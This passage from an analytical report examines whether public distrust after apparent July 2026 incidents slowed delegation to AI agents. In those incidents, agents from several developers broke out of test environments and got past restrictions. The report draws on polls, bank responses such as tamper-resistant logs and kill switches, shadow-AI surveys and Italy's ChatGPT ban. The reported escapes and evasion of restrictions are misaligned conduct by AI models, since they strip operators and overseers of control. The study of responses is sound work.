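Trust can also recover after an apology, though not completely. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust in a robot doing construction tasks. The average score was 65.3 before the robot started and 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully. It fell to 57.0 when the robot failed and returned to 65.6 when it apologised with a sad face. After another task, with a second failure and a second apology, trust settled at 61.0, about four points below where it started.

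*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as violations accumulate, and that a broken promise does more harm than a simpler repair would have done. A developer therefore takes a risk if it promises that its agents will never again leave a test environment. Explaining what the system can learn from a failure may work better, since Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that people trust algorithms more when they see errors as opportunities for the algorithm to improve.

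*A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with people who used AI agents as companions and so had reasons to keep them. When one woman's agent modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she restricted it to read-only access. Another participant lost patience with repairing hers after many failures. People who are emotionally attached to an agent are probably more forgiving than a purchasing department, but any user could respond to failures by cutting an agent's permissions, which reduces delegation even if they keep the agent.

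All of this describes how people treat the system that let them down. After a rogue outbreak, most people would distrust agents that had done nothing to them, and no single party could apologise for all agents. Their trust might still recover because their own agents kept working. But in a series of outbreaks, each one would interrupt the recovery, and apologies would count for less each time.

### Polls before and after July 2026

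Polls could show whether the break-ins of July 2026 turned the public against agents only if they included the same question before and after. None of the available polls does this for AI agents specifically.

The closest comparison concerns AI in general. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 55% of the 1,397 American adults Quinnipiac University questioned on 19–23 March expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure had been 44% a year earlier. On 30 September, after the incidents, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 53% and described this as little changed. The difference is well within the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error. There was therefore no visible rise after the incidents, while the earlier 11-point rise happened without a break-in on this scale.

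This is evidence against a large general backlash, but the question is crude. Someone who already expected more harm than good in March could become much more hostile to agents by September and still give the same answer. The incidents also caused little damage that ordinary people could feel.

Pew Research Center has a longer series on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who are more concerned as 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and between 50% and 52% since then. Pew published the 2026 figure of 52% in August and September, but it surveyed the 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, before the break-ins, so the figure doesn't reflect a reaction to them (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The overall share has stayed nearly flat since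 2023, while concern has risen from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

Other polls measured opinion only after July. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. Neither result is directly comparable with Pew's June figure, because the polls asked different questions.

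The September polls are more useful for showing whom people blame. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Quinnipiac University's respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News's respondents ranked the two in the same order. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

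Longoni and colleagues' comparison of brands and algorithms suggests that distrust of one agent should spread less to the rest if people hold the companies responsible. People who blame the companies are also more likely to demand regulation than to refuse to deal with agents, and regulation is the form of pressure most likely to reach the laboratories. An outbreak that emptied bank accounts or shut hospitals could still make people much angrier at the agents themselves. B2 is plausible after an event like that, but the months after July provide no clear example of it.

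## Check whether distrust reduces the work given to agents

Premise B3 of the brake argument requires that distrust create friction, and that this friction reduce the amount of work and decisions people hand to agents. That may not happen, since a bank executive can be alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face and still leave all the bank's agents running. A firm that "reins in" its agents may be doing any of three things, which differ greatly in how much they reduce delegation.

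Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. After a scare, the company could switch the agent off and have a clerk pay the invoices again. It could limit the agent to small invoices and give the clerk the rest. Or it could let the agent keep paying every invoice, while a second system logs each payment and a manager can stop the agent at any moment.

Switching the agent off ends the delegation, and limiting it to small invoices reduces it. Logging the payments leaves the delegation unchanged, because the agent still makes the same decisions. The log and the stop button lower the risk of losing control of the agent, but they do little against gradual disempowerment, because the company still doesn't need the clerk. Closer monitoring can therefore make agents safer without slowing delegation, and that kind of safety gain doesn't support the argument that hostility helps by slowing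 delegation.

Gartner (2026), a business research firm, sorts agents into four levels that help distinguish these responses. At the first level, an agent can only read data and answer the person who asked. At the second, it drafts or recommends, and people carry out the actions. At the third, it acts only after a person approves each action. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits while people review logs and exceptions. Adding logs to a fourth-level agent does not change its level. Moving it to the third level formally removes its authority to act alone, though Gartner warns that the quality of approvals can decline when people are rushed or tired.

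### How American banks responded

The most detailed account of a reaction to the July incidents is about banks. It comes from a Reuters report, carried by Hindustan Times in the autumn, that relies on unnamed people at banks and in the industry. Several large and mid-sized American banks set up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions, whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses, and what extra protection they needed. None of the banks had suffered such an incident. They were reacting to what one company's agents had done to another, so distrust had spread beyond the companies involved and had consequences.

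Most of the measures reduced the agents' authority. Four sources said banks were limiting what internal agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said banks were giving agents fewer credentials, restricting the activities and systems open to them, and keeping test environments separate from the systems that run daily business. One source said banks also limited how long an agent could work. Limits on how much work an agent could do were meant to contain its cost and the damage it could cause.

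Other measures involved monitoring the agents more closely. One source said that banks needed to record which systems an agent had opened, what it had done there and whether a person had approved it. Banks were making those records harder for agents to access, so that an agent couldn't alter the evidence of its own actions. They were also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. Four sources said that banks were reviewing kill switches, which would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. This doesn't mean that the banks had installed them.

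Shutting down an agent can interrupt a bank's business, so banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. If the backup were a team of trained staff, the bank could more easily take these tasks back from agents, and its staff would keep their skills. Using another program as the backup would only keep the bank open.

The report contains very little evidence that banks were using fewer agents. One source described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models, but a bank can delay adopting a new model and keep running the same agents on an older one. All the major American banks still use agents in areas such as wealth management and payments.

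Three sources also acknowledged that some of the access controls predated July and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* described similar arrangements in June 2025 at BNY, where one agent found weaknesses in the bank's systems and wrote patches for them, then asked a human manager for approval. Neither that agent nor another that validated payment instructions had broad access to company information. Banks had also been blocking other companies' agents from customers' accounts before restricting their own. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said on the bank's third-quarter earnings call that letting in just any outside agent was too risky.

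The first half of B3, that distrust produces friction, is therefore well supported for banks, but the second half isn't, because no source reported how much less work the agents were doing. A limit on running time, for example, has no effect on an agent that always finishes earlier. Tighter controls might even increase delegation later, since a bank that trusts its kill switch has less reason to keep an agent away from important work. Banks also already employ people to control who can access what, which many firms don't. A small company without such staff may only be able to leave an agent on or turn it off, so it could react to a scare more drastically or not at all.

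### Companies that have withdrawn an agent

Company surveys suggest firms often withdraw agents. Sinch, which sells communication services to businesses, commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 people who lead customer communications. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent because of a governance failure. The leading reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements or damage to the brand (22%) and actions the company couldn't audit (16%).

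Most of the same people were still expanding their use of AI. Nearly two thirds already had agents in operation, 88% expected to have them in full production within a year, and 98% were raising their AI investment. The 74% would include a firm that withdrew one chatbot and launched ten others. Some of the money also goes into supervision, with 75% reporting investment in trust, security and compliance, compared with 63% in the AI technology itself.

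The share of firms that had rolled back an agent was higher, at 81%, among those that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures sooner. If so, closer monitoring can lead firms to give agents less authority, because firms that see more mistakes have more reasons to intervene. But Sinch sells communications infrastructure and argues that such infrastructure should handle much of the safety work that engineers now do themselves, so it benefits if companies find their own guardrails inadequate.

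A second company survey, by the IT services firm Infosys and HfS Research, covered 500 large businesses. According to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16% had deployed agents across the enterprise, and 12% were comfortable giving them broad access to sensitive data. The survey report, which came out "earlier this year", attributes this caution to weak governance, data access and accountability, although Business Standard presents it as caution about rogue agents. Firms that had never given their agents much authority can't have taken it away in response to the events of July, so the survey is more useful as a sign of how little authority many agents already had.

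Gartner made a forecast on 26 May 2026 that resembles these results. It predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they had discovered only after incidents in production. The forecast predates the July break-ins, so it can't be evidence of their effects. The 40% also includes enterprises that only demote agents, which would keep working. Three weeks earlier, Gartner (2026) had forecast that spending on agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. The two forecasts are compatible if companies demote some agents while buying many more.

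In both the Sinch survey and Gartner's forecast, firms respond to failures of their own agents. This is good evidence that a firm will cut an agent's authority when the agent causes trouble inside the firm, but weaker evidence about what a firm will do when it has only read about trouble elsewhere.

Technical tools can also make it easier to keep agents after a scare. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes a product from JetStream Security that can isolate and restart a single agent without shutting down the rest. It is less clear whether firms could use such a tool in time. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes.

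### Adoption before and after July

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, has the best-known figures on agents in large firms. It found that the share of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller firms it stayed at 22%. McKinsey published the survey in August but carried it out between 4 May and 8 June, before the break-ins, so it shows the rapid growth among large firms that hostility would have had to slow.

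Two measures of AI use at work in America had fallen by late 2025, before agents broke into Hugging Face. The Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in producing goods and services in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from a release in late 2025 that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at firms with more than 250 employees. A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September that year. If the Census figures fell again after July 2026, distrust of agents would be only one possible reason. Cost would be another, since about a fifth of the respondents to McKinsey's survey said that the operating costs of AI had constrained their use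 of it.

Goldman Sachs did survey 2,473 alumni of its American small-business programme shortly after the incidents, between 10 and 24 August. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 77% in 2025 and 56% in 2024. The share of users who relied on it for financial analysis and business planning had risen from 18% to 42% in two years. These owners hadn't abandoned AI in the month after the break-ins. But alumni of a business course aren't typical small-business owners, and asking a chatbot about cash flow isn't delegating work to an agent.

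More recent revenue figures cover a quarter that fell mostly after the first disclosures. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) reports, from the company's filing with the US securities regulator, that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in April–June to $17.0 billion in July–September. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year had grown from more than 950 to more than 11,900 within twelve months. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, up nearly 50% from the previous one, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

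Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) describes a sharp increase in demand for OpenAI's agents in the weeks before mid-August, especially for its coding agent, Codex. This is particularly hard to reconcile with the brake argument because OpenAI's agents had caused the largest incident, so customers should have turned away from OpenAI first.

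At first glance, Anthropic's figures look more like a scare. The company publishes a run rate, which projects annual sales by adding 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times a month of subscription fees. The run rate passed $47 billion in May and reached about $65 billion at the end of July. By Ehsan's calculation, it was about $71 billion at the end of September, and the filing puts it at about $81 billion at the end of October. So growth slowed in August and September and sped up again in October, as it would if customers had hesitated for two months and then come back.

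There are other explanations. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weaker quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', to problems with data retention and possibly to seasonal effects. OpenAI was cutting prices and had competitive new models. Since OpenAI sped up while Anthropic slowed down, it seems more likely that some customers switched to another supplier than that they stopped using agents.

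The run rates themselves may be wrong. In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at around $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) later reported that documents shared with the company's backers put it close to $50 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors had reached the higher figure by adding 70% growth to an earlier figure of $40 billion. A person who spoke to CNBC gave another explanation, that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships. Either way, a $20 billion error could easily hide a modest effect of public distrust.

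Even accurate revenue figures are a rough measure of delegation. They include chatbots, which answer questions without taking over any task. When a developer cuts its prices, the same revenue pays for more work. A company that has one model check another spends more on AI without delegating more, and an agent that must wait for approval may use as much computing power as one that acts alone. Given the revenue figures, a broad refusal to buy AI is very unlikely. But the figures are consistent with what the banks did, which was to keep their agents but give them less authority.

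Anthropic warned investors in a filing that a significant safety incident involving any developer's frontier AI could cause public backlash and harm Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies use the risk sections of filings to list what might go wrong, so the warning doesn't mean that customers had started to leave.

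### Robotaxis after the Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Within days, Cruise halted driverless service nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

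Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept operating in the same city, even after a crowd there set one of its cars on fire in February 2024. It was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025, so people handed more driving to machines even though one firm had withdrawn.

Robotaxis should be an easy target for hostility. Anyone can see that a car has no driver, and in California a single agency can take its permit away. Nobody needs a comparable permit to run an agent that pays invoices. If anger couldn't stop the growth of robotaxis, it is probably even less able to stop the growth of office agents. The friction with the greatest effect, the suspension, came from a regulator rather than from passengers.

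The comparison has limits, however, because Waymo could point to its own safety record, whereas several AI developers had incidents in quick succession in 2026. After OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models on 5 August, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Within days, researchers found that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also left its test environment. Customers therefore had fewer suppliers without an incident to choose from. An outbreak that shut hospitals could also lead to much stronger restrictions than the Cruise accident did, which injured one person.

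### How much faster adoption would have been

The Cruise accident may have slowed the spread of robotaxis even though Waymo has grown. Likewise, adoption of agents can rise every month and still grow more slowly than it would have without the July incidents. The brake argument requires only that adoption slow, not that it fall. Measuring the slowdown requires a counterfactual estimate of adoption without the incidents.

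Forecasts make poor counterfactuals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that investors cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion after the third quarter. If that number is a run rate, as its size suggests, the company had already passed it by the end of October. Extending an old trend can also mislead. AI use among the Goldman Sachs alumni rose by 21 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 but by only 9 in the following year. Only 23% of them were still not using AI in 2025, so another 21-point rise would have required nearly all of the remaining non-users to start.

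A better method is to compare sectors that the incidents affected to different degrees. Banks are highly exposed, because a rogue agent could move money. Publishers are less exposed if their agents mainly sort archives and check text. Suppose someone counts, in each sector, the tasks that agents complete without human approval, and sets each sector's count for January 2026 at 100. The figures in this table are invented.

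| Sector | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Growth before July | Growth after July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 100 | 150 | 195 | 50% | 30% |
| Publishers | 100 | 140 | 189 | 40% | 35% |

Growth slowed by 20 percentage points at the banks and by 5 at the publishers. The publishers perhaps slowed because the easiest tasks had already gone to agents, and the banks would presumably have slowed for the same reason. That leaves 15 points attributable to the incidents. Without them, the banks would have grown by 45% and reached 217.5. They reached 195, about 10% less. At the pace they would otherwise have kept, that is a delay of slightly less than two months. Their use of agents still nearly doubled over the year.

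Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if growth in the two sectors would have changed by the same amount without the incidents. Nobody can observe that, but one can check whether growth in the two sectors rose and fell together in earlier periods. Other events that affect one sector more than the other would distort the result. OpenAI's price cuts may have mattered more to publishers than to banks, and the company cancelled a planned model on safety grounds, which would hold back use without any customer refusing it.

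The comparison would underestimate the effect if publishers also became afraid and restricted their agents, because their slowdown would be mistaken for a normal one. This is a real possibility because people readily generalise from one AI system to others. The timing is also unclear, since the disclosures stretched over several weeks and some banks had started tightening their controls earlier.

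The example counts only tasks that agents complete without approval, because counting agents or spending would miss a bank that kept every agent but required approval for half of their actions. The count would still fall if staff gave the required approvals without looking, even though little would have changed. The banks' records would also omit any tasks that employees kept giving to agents without telling anyone, so part of the 10% shortfall could be work that agents were still doing.

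## Trace where the refused automation goes

If a bank forbids its staff to use agents to check loan files, its records will soon show no agents doing so. Staff may be checking the files themselves again. But an analyst may also be running the files through a private account, or the bank may have hired a contractor whose agents check them. The bank's records would look much the same in each case.

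According to premise D3 of the displacement argument, a substantial share of the refused visible delegation continues as hidden delegation. Measuring this share requires knowing how many tasks agents would have done openly without the restriction and how many extra tasks they do in secret because of it. Existing secret use doesn't count, since the restriction didn't cause it. Work that moves to another approved tool, or to a firm that uses agents openly, doesn't count either, though it hasn't stopped.

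The share of people who break a rule can't substitute for these numbers. Suppose a company of 100 people openly hands agents 1,000 tasks a week, then bans them, and 35 people ignore the ban. If each of the 35 secretly delegates four tasks a week, agents still do 140. If staff were already secretly delegating 40 tasks a week before the ban, it displaced 100, so the displaced share is 10%. But if the 35 were the heaviest users, who had delegated 800 of the 1,000 tasks, and they move all 800 to private accounts, the displaced share is 80%.

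### Staff who keep using AI

PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports Wakefield Research's April survey of 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They all worked outside IT, for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Among those who had used AI for work, 66% had done so while believing that company policy didn't allow it. The share was 72% at companies with at least 1,500 employees and 60% at smaller ones. The title makes the 66% look like a share of all office workers.

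Employers eventually found out about much of this. Of the people who had broken the rules, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning, and 53% had received informal feedback. But 39% would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal, and half had done work tasks with AI on personal devices, where an employer is unlikely to notice.

Managers seem to break the rules more than their staff. In a March 2026 survey of 2,001 British and American employees, 65% of senior decision-makers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31% of other staff, according to TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*. The figure was 48% for all respondents, according to Channel Insider's *TrustedTech*, and 59% in finance, according to Lagonsin's *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI* (2026). So unapproved use was probably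 already common in the banking industry when some banks tightened their controls on agents after July.

In the same survey, nearly a third of employees said they would go on using AI even if the rules prohibited it and they risked disciplinary action, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. TechRadar's *Could your CEO be the weakest link* puts the figure for senior decision-makers at 28%. So the managers who break today's rules most often don't appear more determined than their staff to defy a ban. But they write the policies and oversee the teams, and some may avoid approved tools because they don't want anyone to track what they do.

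In Poland, the security company ESET and its partner DAGMA sponsored a survey of 1,026 people who work at a computer at least three days a week. Infor.pl's *Pracownicy nie rezygnują z AI nawet, gdy firma tego zakazuje* reports that 62% used AI in their jobs. Of these users, 35% (about 22% of the whole sample) said they would try to get round a block if their employer restricted their favourite tools, and 26% would produce the material on their own equipment. Some of the 65% who didn't say they would evade a block might still do so.

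None of these surveys gives the displaced share. PagerDuty's question covers anyone who has ever broken the rule, so one pasted email counts as much as a year of daily use. The Polish question is about what people think they would do. Hale (2026) reports in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. That figure reflects how often people use the tools, but it still counts people rather than work.

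The PagerDuty, TrustedTech and Polish surveys also took place before July 2026. Their respondents were mostly reacting to rules that got in their way, and people who resent a rule have more reason to break it than people who share the fear behind it. If an outbreak frightened staff as well as management, evasion could be lower than these figures suggest.

### Who paid for the surveys and what they leave out

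The companies behind these surveys sell products or services that a worried employer might buy. This affects which results reach the headline and what the sponsors conclude from them, though it doesn't make the answers false. ChannelBuzz.ca's *68% of security leaders admit to unauthorized AI usage* (2025), on research by the security company UpGuard, claims that blocking applications can't solve the problem because 41% of employees find a way around it. If that figure is right, the other 59% don't, so blocking could still keep a lot of work from going to AI.

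Some evidence comes from outside the security business. Lichtenberg (2025) reports a study by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. But the 90% figure doesn't measure how many workers at each company do this. Many of the companies may also have offered no tool of their own, in which case no refusal pushed workers to personal accounts.

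Some staff hide the fact that they are not using AI. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 80% of white-collar workers refuse to follow their employers' demands to adopt it. That figure seems to conflict with the other surveys, though one person can ignore the company's chatbot and use a private one. If many employees quietly do the work themselves, an employer who counts licences will overestimate how much the company has delegated. Such refusal would support the argument that hostility acts as a brake on delegation, but it would be as hard to detect as shadow AI.

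The surveys' biggest gap is that they mostly cover AI tools in general, including chatbots, rather than delegation to agents. An employee can use a chatbot without the employer's help, but an agent that pays suppliers needs access to the company's bank account. If the company shuts that agent down, the clerk who gets the invoices back can check them with a private chatbot but can't easily have a private agent pay them. The share of refused automation that moves to private tools is therefore probably higher for drafting and analysis than for work that depends on company accounts.

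Some workers get around that barrier. Rowe reports in *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* that 51% of 2,000 people surveyed in the United Kingdom and the United States for the security company BlackFog had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Almost one in five of the Polish workers said they relied on autonomous agents, though the published result doesn't separate approved agents from unapproved ones. These two figures are the closest the surveys come to measuring hidden delegation in the strict sense.

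When staff turn to private tools, the employer can no longer see the work, and neither can anyone who relies on the employer's records, such as an auditor or a regulator. The AI company that runs the private account may have a log, but it doesn't know which bank or hospital the work belongs to and has no duty to check it. Customers can't see the work either, even when it involves their data. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of office workers had entered customer data into public AI tools.

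### The cost of admitting it

Hostility can lead people to hide their AI use even where no rule forbids it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge supervisors, professors, analysts and others who disclose that they used AI. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in those who said nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

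This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, but only if they can keep it secret. In the last experiment, people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. An employee who expects to be found out is therefore better off disclosing it, while one who works alone on a private laptop has good reason to keep quiet. The 48% of rule-breakers in PagerDuty's survey who faced formal consequences had apparently misjudged their chances of being caught, or thought the time saved was worth the risk.

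Employees describe the same incentive when asked why they hide their AI use. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports that 45% of workers had used AI without telling a manager, and that the top reasons included fear of looking lazy, dishonest or less competent. In PagerDuty's survey, a third of those who used AI for work would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers and 30% to avoid judgement from coworkers. Only 29% said they wouldn't hide it at all. Coworkers' reactions differ between countries. Among people who had broken the rules, 47% in Japan had met with disapproval from coworkers, compared with 28% overall.

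After a rogue outbreak, colleagues and customers would probably think worse of anyone who relies on agents. That would give some people a reason to stop using them and others a reason to say less about their use. The experiments compare disclosure with silence, so they can show that people benefit from staying silent, but not how many would give up AI instead. A fall in reported use after an outbreak would therefore be poor evidence of a fall in actual use, because people who had answered honestly before would have more to lose by doing so again.

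### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A sudden national ban offers better evidence than what people say about themselves. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. Developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could use the difference-in-differences method to compare Italians with other Europeans before and during the ban.

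Italian developers should have produced less than their neighbours if they depended on ChatGPT and obeyed the ban, but about as much as before if they got round it easily. Their output may also have held steady because ChatGPT hadn't made much difference to their work.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation. Google searches about tools for getting round internet blocks were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and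 averaged about 21 points higher over the week. The paper concluded that people quickly found ways past the ban but lost a couple of days' work looking for them.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that paper. It compared the output of more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before the ban and the first four under it. It found no significant effect on overall output, so the earlier 50% figure should carry little weight. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record productive activity in the first two working days of the ban. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems in their projects.

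The evidence of evasion is also weaker than it looks, and the later paper calls it "tentative". Google's index measures searches relative to other searches in the same country and period, so a rise of 52 points doesn't mean that half of Italy's developers were looking for a way around the ban, and those who searched for a tool didn't necessarily use it. Traffic through one less visible part of Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor traffic hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that many organisations prohibit such tools on their own devices, so evasion may have happened mainly on private devices and home networks. That matches the surveys, in which forbidden work also tends to move to personal equipment.

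In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. They measured productivity by the projects people started, the code they added and the changes they proposed. Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they spent more effort reviewing and discussing each other's work. Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether evasion of the ban or a switch to other AI tools could have distorted the estimates, and they think it unlikely that either did so materially.

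The two studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users briefly did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from having it. The disagreement may be partly because the studies covered different lengths of time and used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything productive on a given day, which would miss someone who was active every day but got less done.

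If the longer study is right, the ban really did stop something, because output wouldn't have fallen for four weeks if nearly everyone had kept using ChatGPT at no cost. Working out how much use stopped takes one more step. Let *g* be the percentage by which ChatGPT raised output before the ban, and *c* the share of that benefit that developers kept or recovered during the ban, by whatever means. The observed fall is then

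fall = (1 − *c*) × *g*

A fall of 6.4% could equally mean that ChatGPT had raised output by 6.4% and nobody found a substitute (*c* = 0), or that it had raised output by 12.8% and developers kept half of the benefit (*c* = 0.5).

The first week is a little more informative because people had less time to adapt. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that week's fall at 8.7%. If all four weeks count equally, the average fall over the other three was about 5.6%. Taking 8.7% as the full effect of losing ChatGPT gives *c* = 1 − 5.6/8.7, or roughly 35%, in the later weeks. This is a rough calculation from two separate estimates, and the difference between them may be chance.

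Even if the 35% were exact, the displaced share would be different. Some developers may have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or to the chatbots Claude and Bard, all of which stayed available in Italy and could be used without breaking the ban. Others may have got used to working without help. Either would make hidden use smaller than 35%. But searches for ways round the ban jumped on the first working day, so some people had probably evaded it within the first week, which would make hidden use larger than the calculation implies.

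Italy's ban didn't stop AI-assisted programming, though it probably had some effect. But this was a mild case, because the authority blocked a single chatbot for a month, before anyone had built a business process around it. A firm whose agents have replaced workers it dismissed would have a much stronger reason to keep those agents running in secret.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

A website has to recognise agents before it can turn them away. The longest-running dispute about this is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log into a customer's shopping account and place orders. Before the browser came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would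 have let Amazon block it.

The order of events fits the displacement argument. Amazon refused Perplexity's agent, and the agent then visited the site without identifying itself. Developers have an incentive to hide their agents, because an agent that identifies itself can lose access it might otherwise have kept. If shops and banks refused every declared agent after an outbreak, each developer would have to choose, as Perplexity did, whether to identify its agent.

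Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customers' accounts. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that don't look at advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A federal judge barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but the order was on hold during the appeal, and a federal appeals court overturned it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on how the main American law against computer hacking applies to agents.

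The court reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had argued for that reading in the case, welcomes it in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The judges also thought a ban would harm consumer choice and hold back a young technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Retail Insight Network notes that they limited the decision to the facts before them and set no general principle about agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

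Amazon then switched from hacking law to contract law in an amended complaint of 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge cut back parts of the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). American law has therefore not settled whether a shop can keep out a customer's agent.

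A shop can still block agents by technical means. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon stopped at least some visits by an agent that, according to Amazon, doesn't identify itself.

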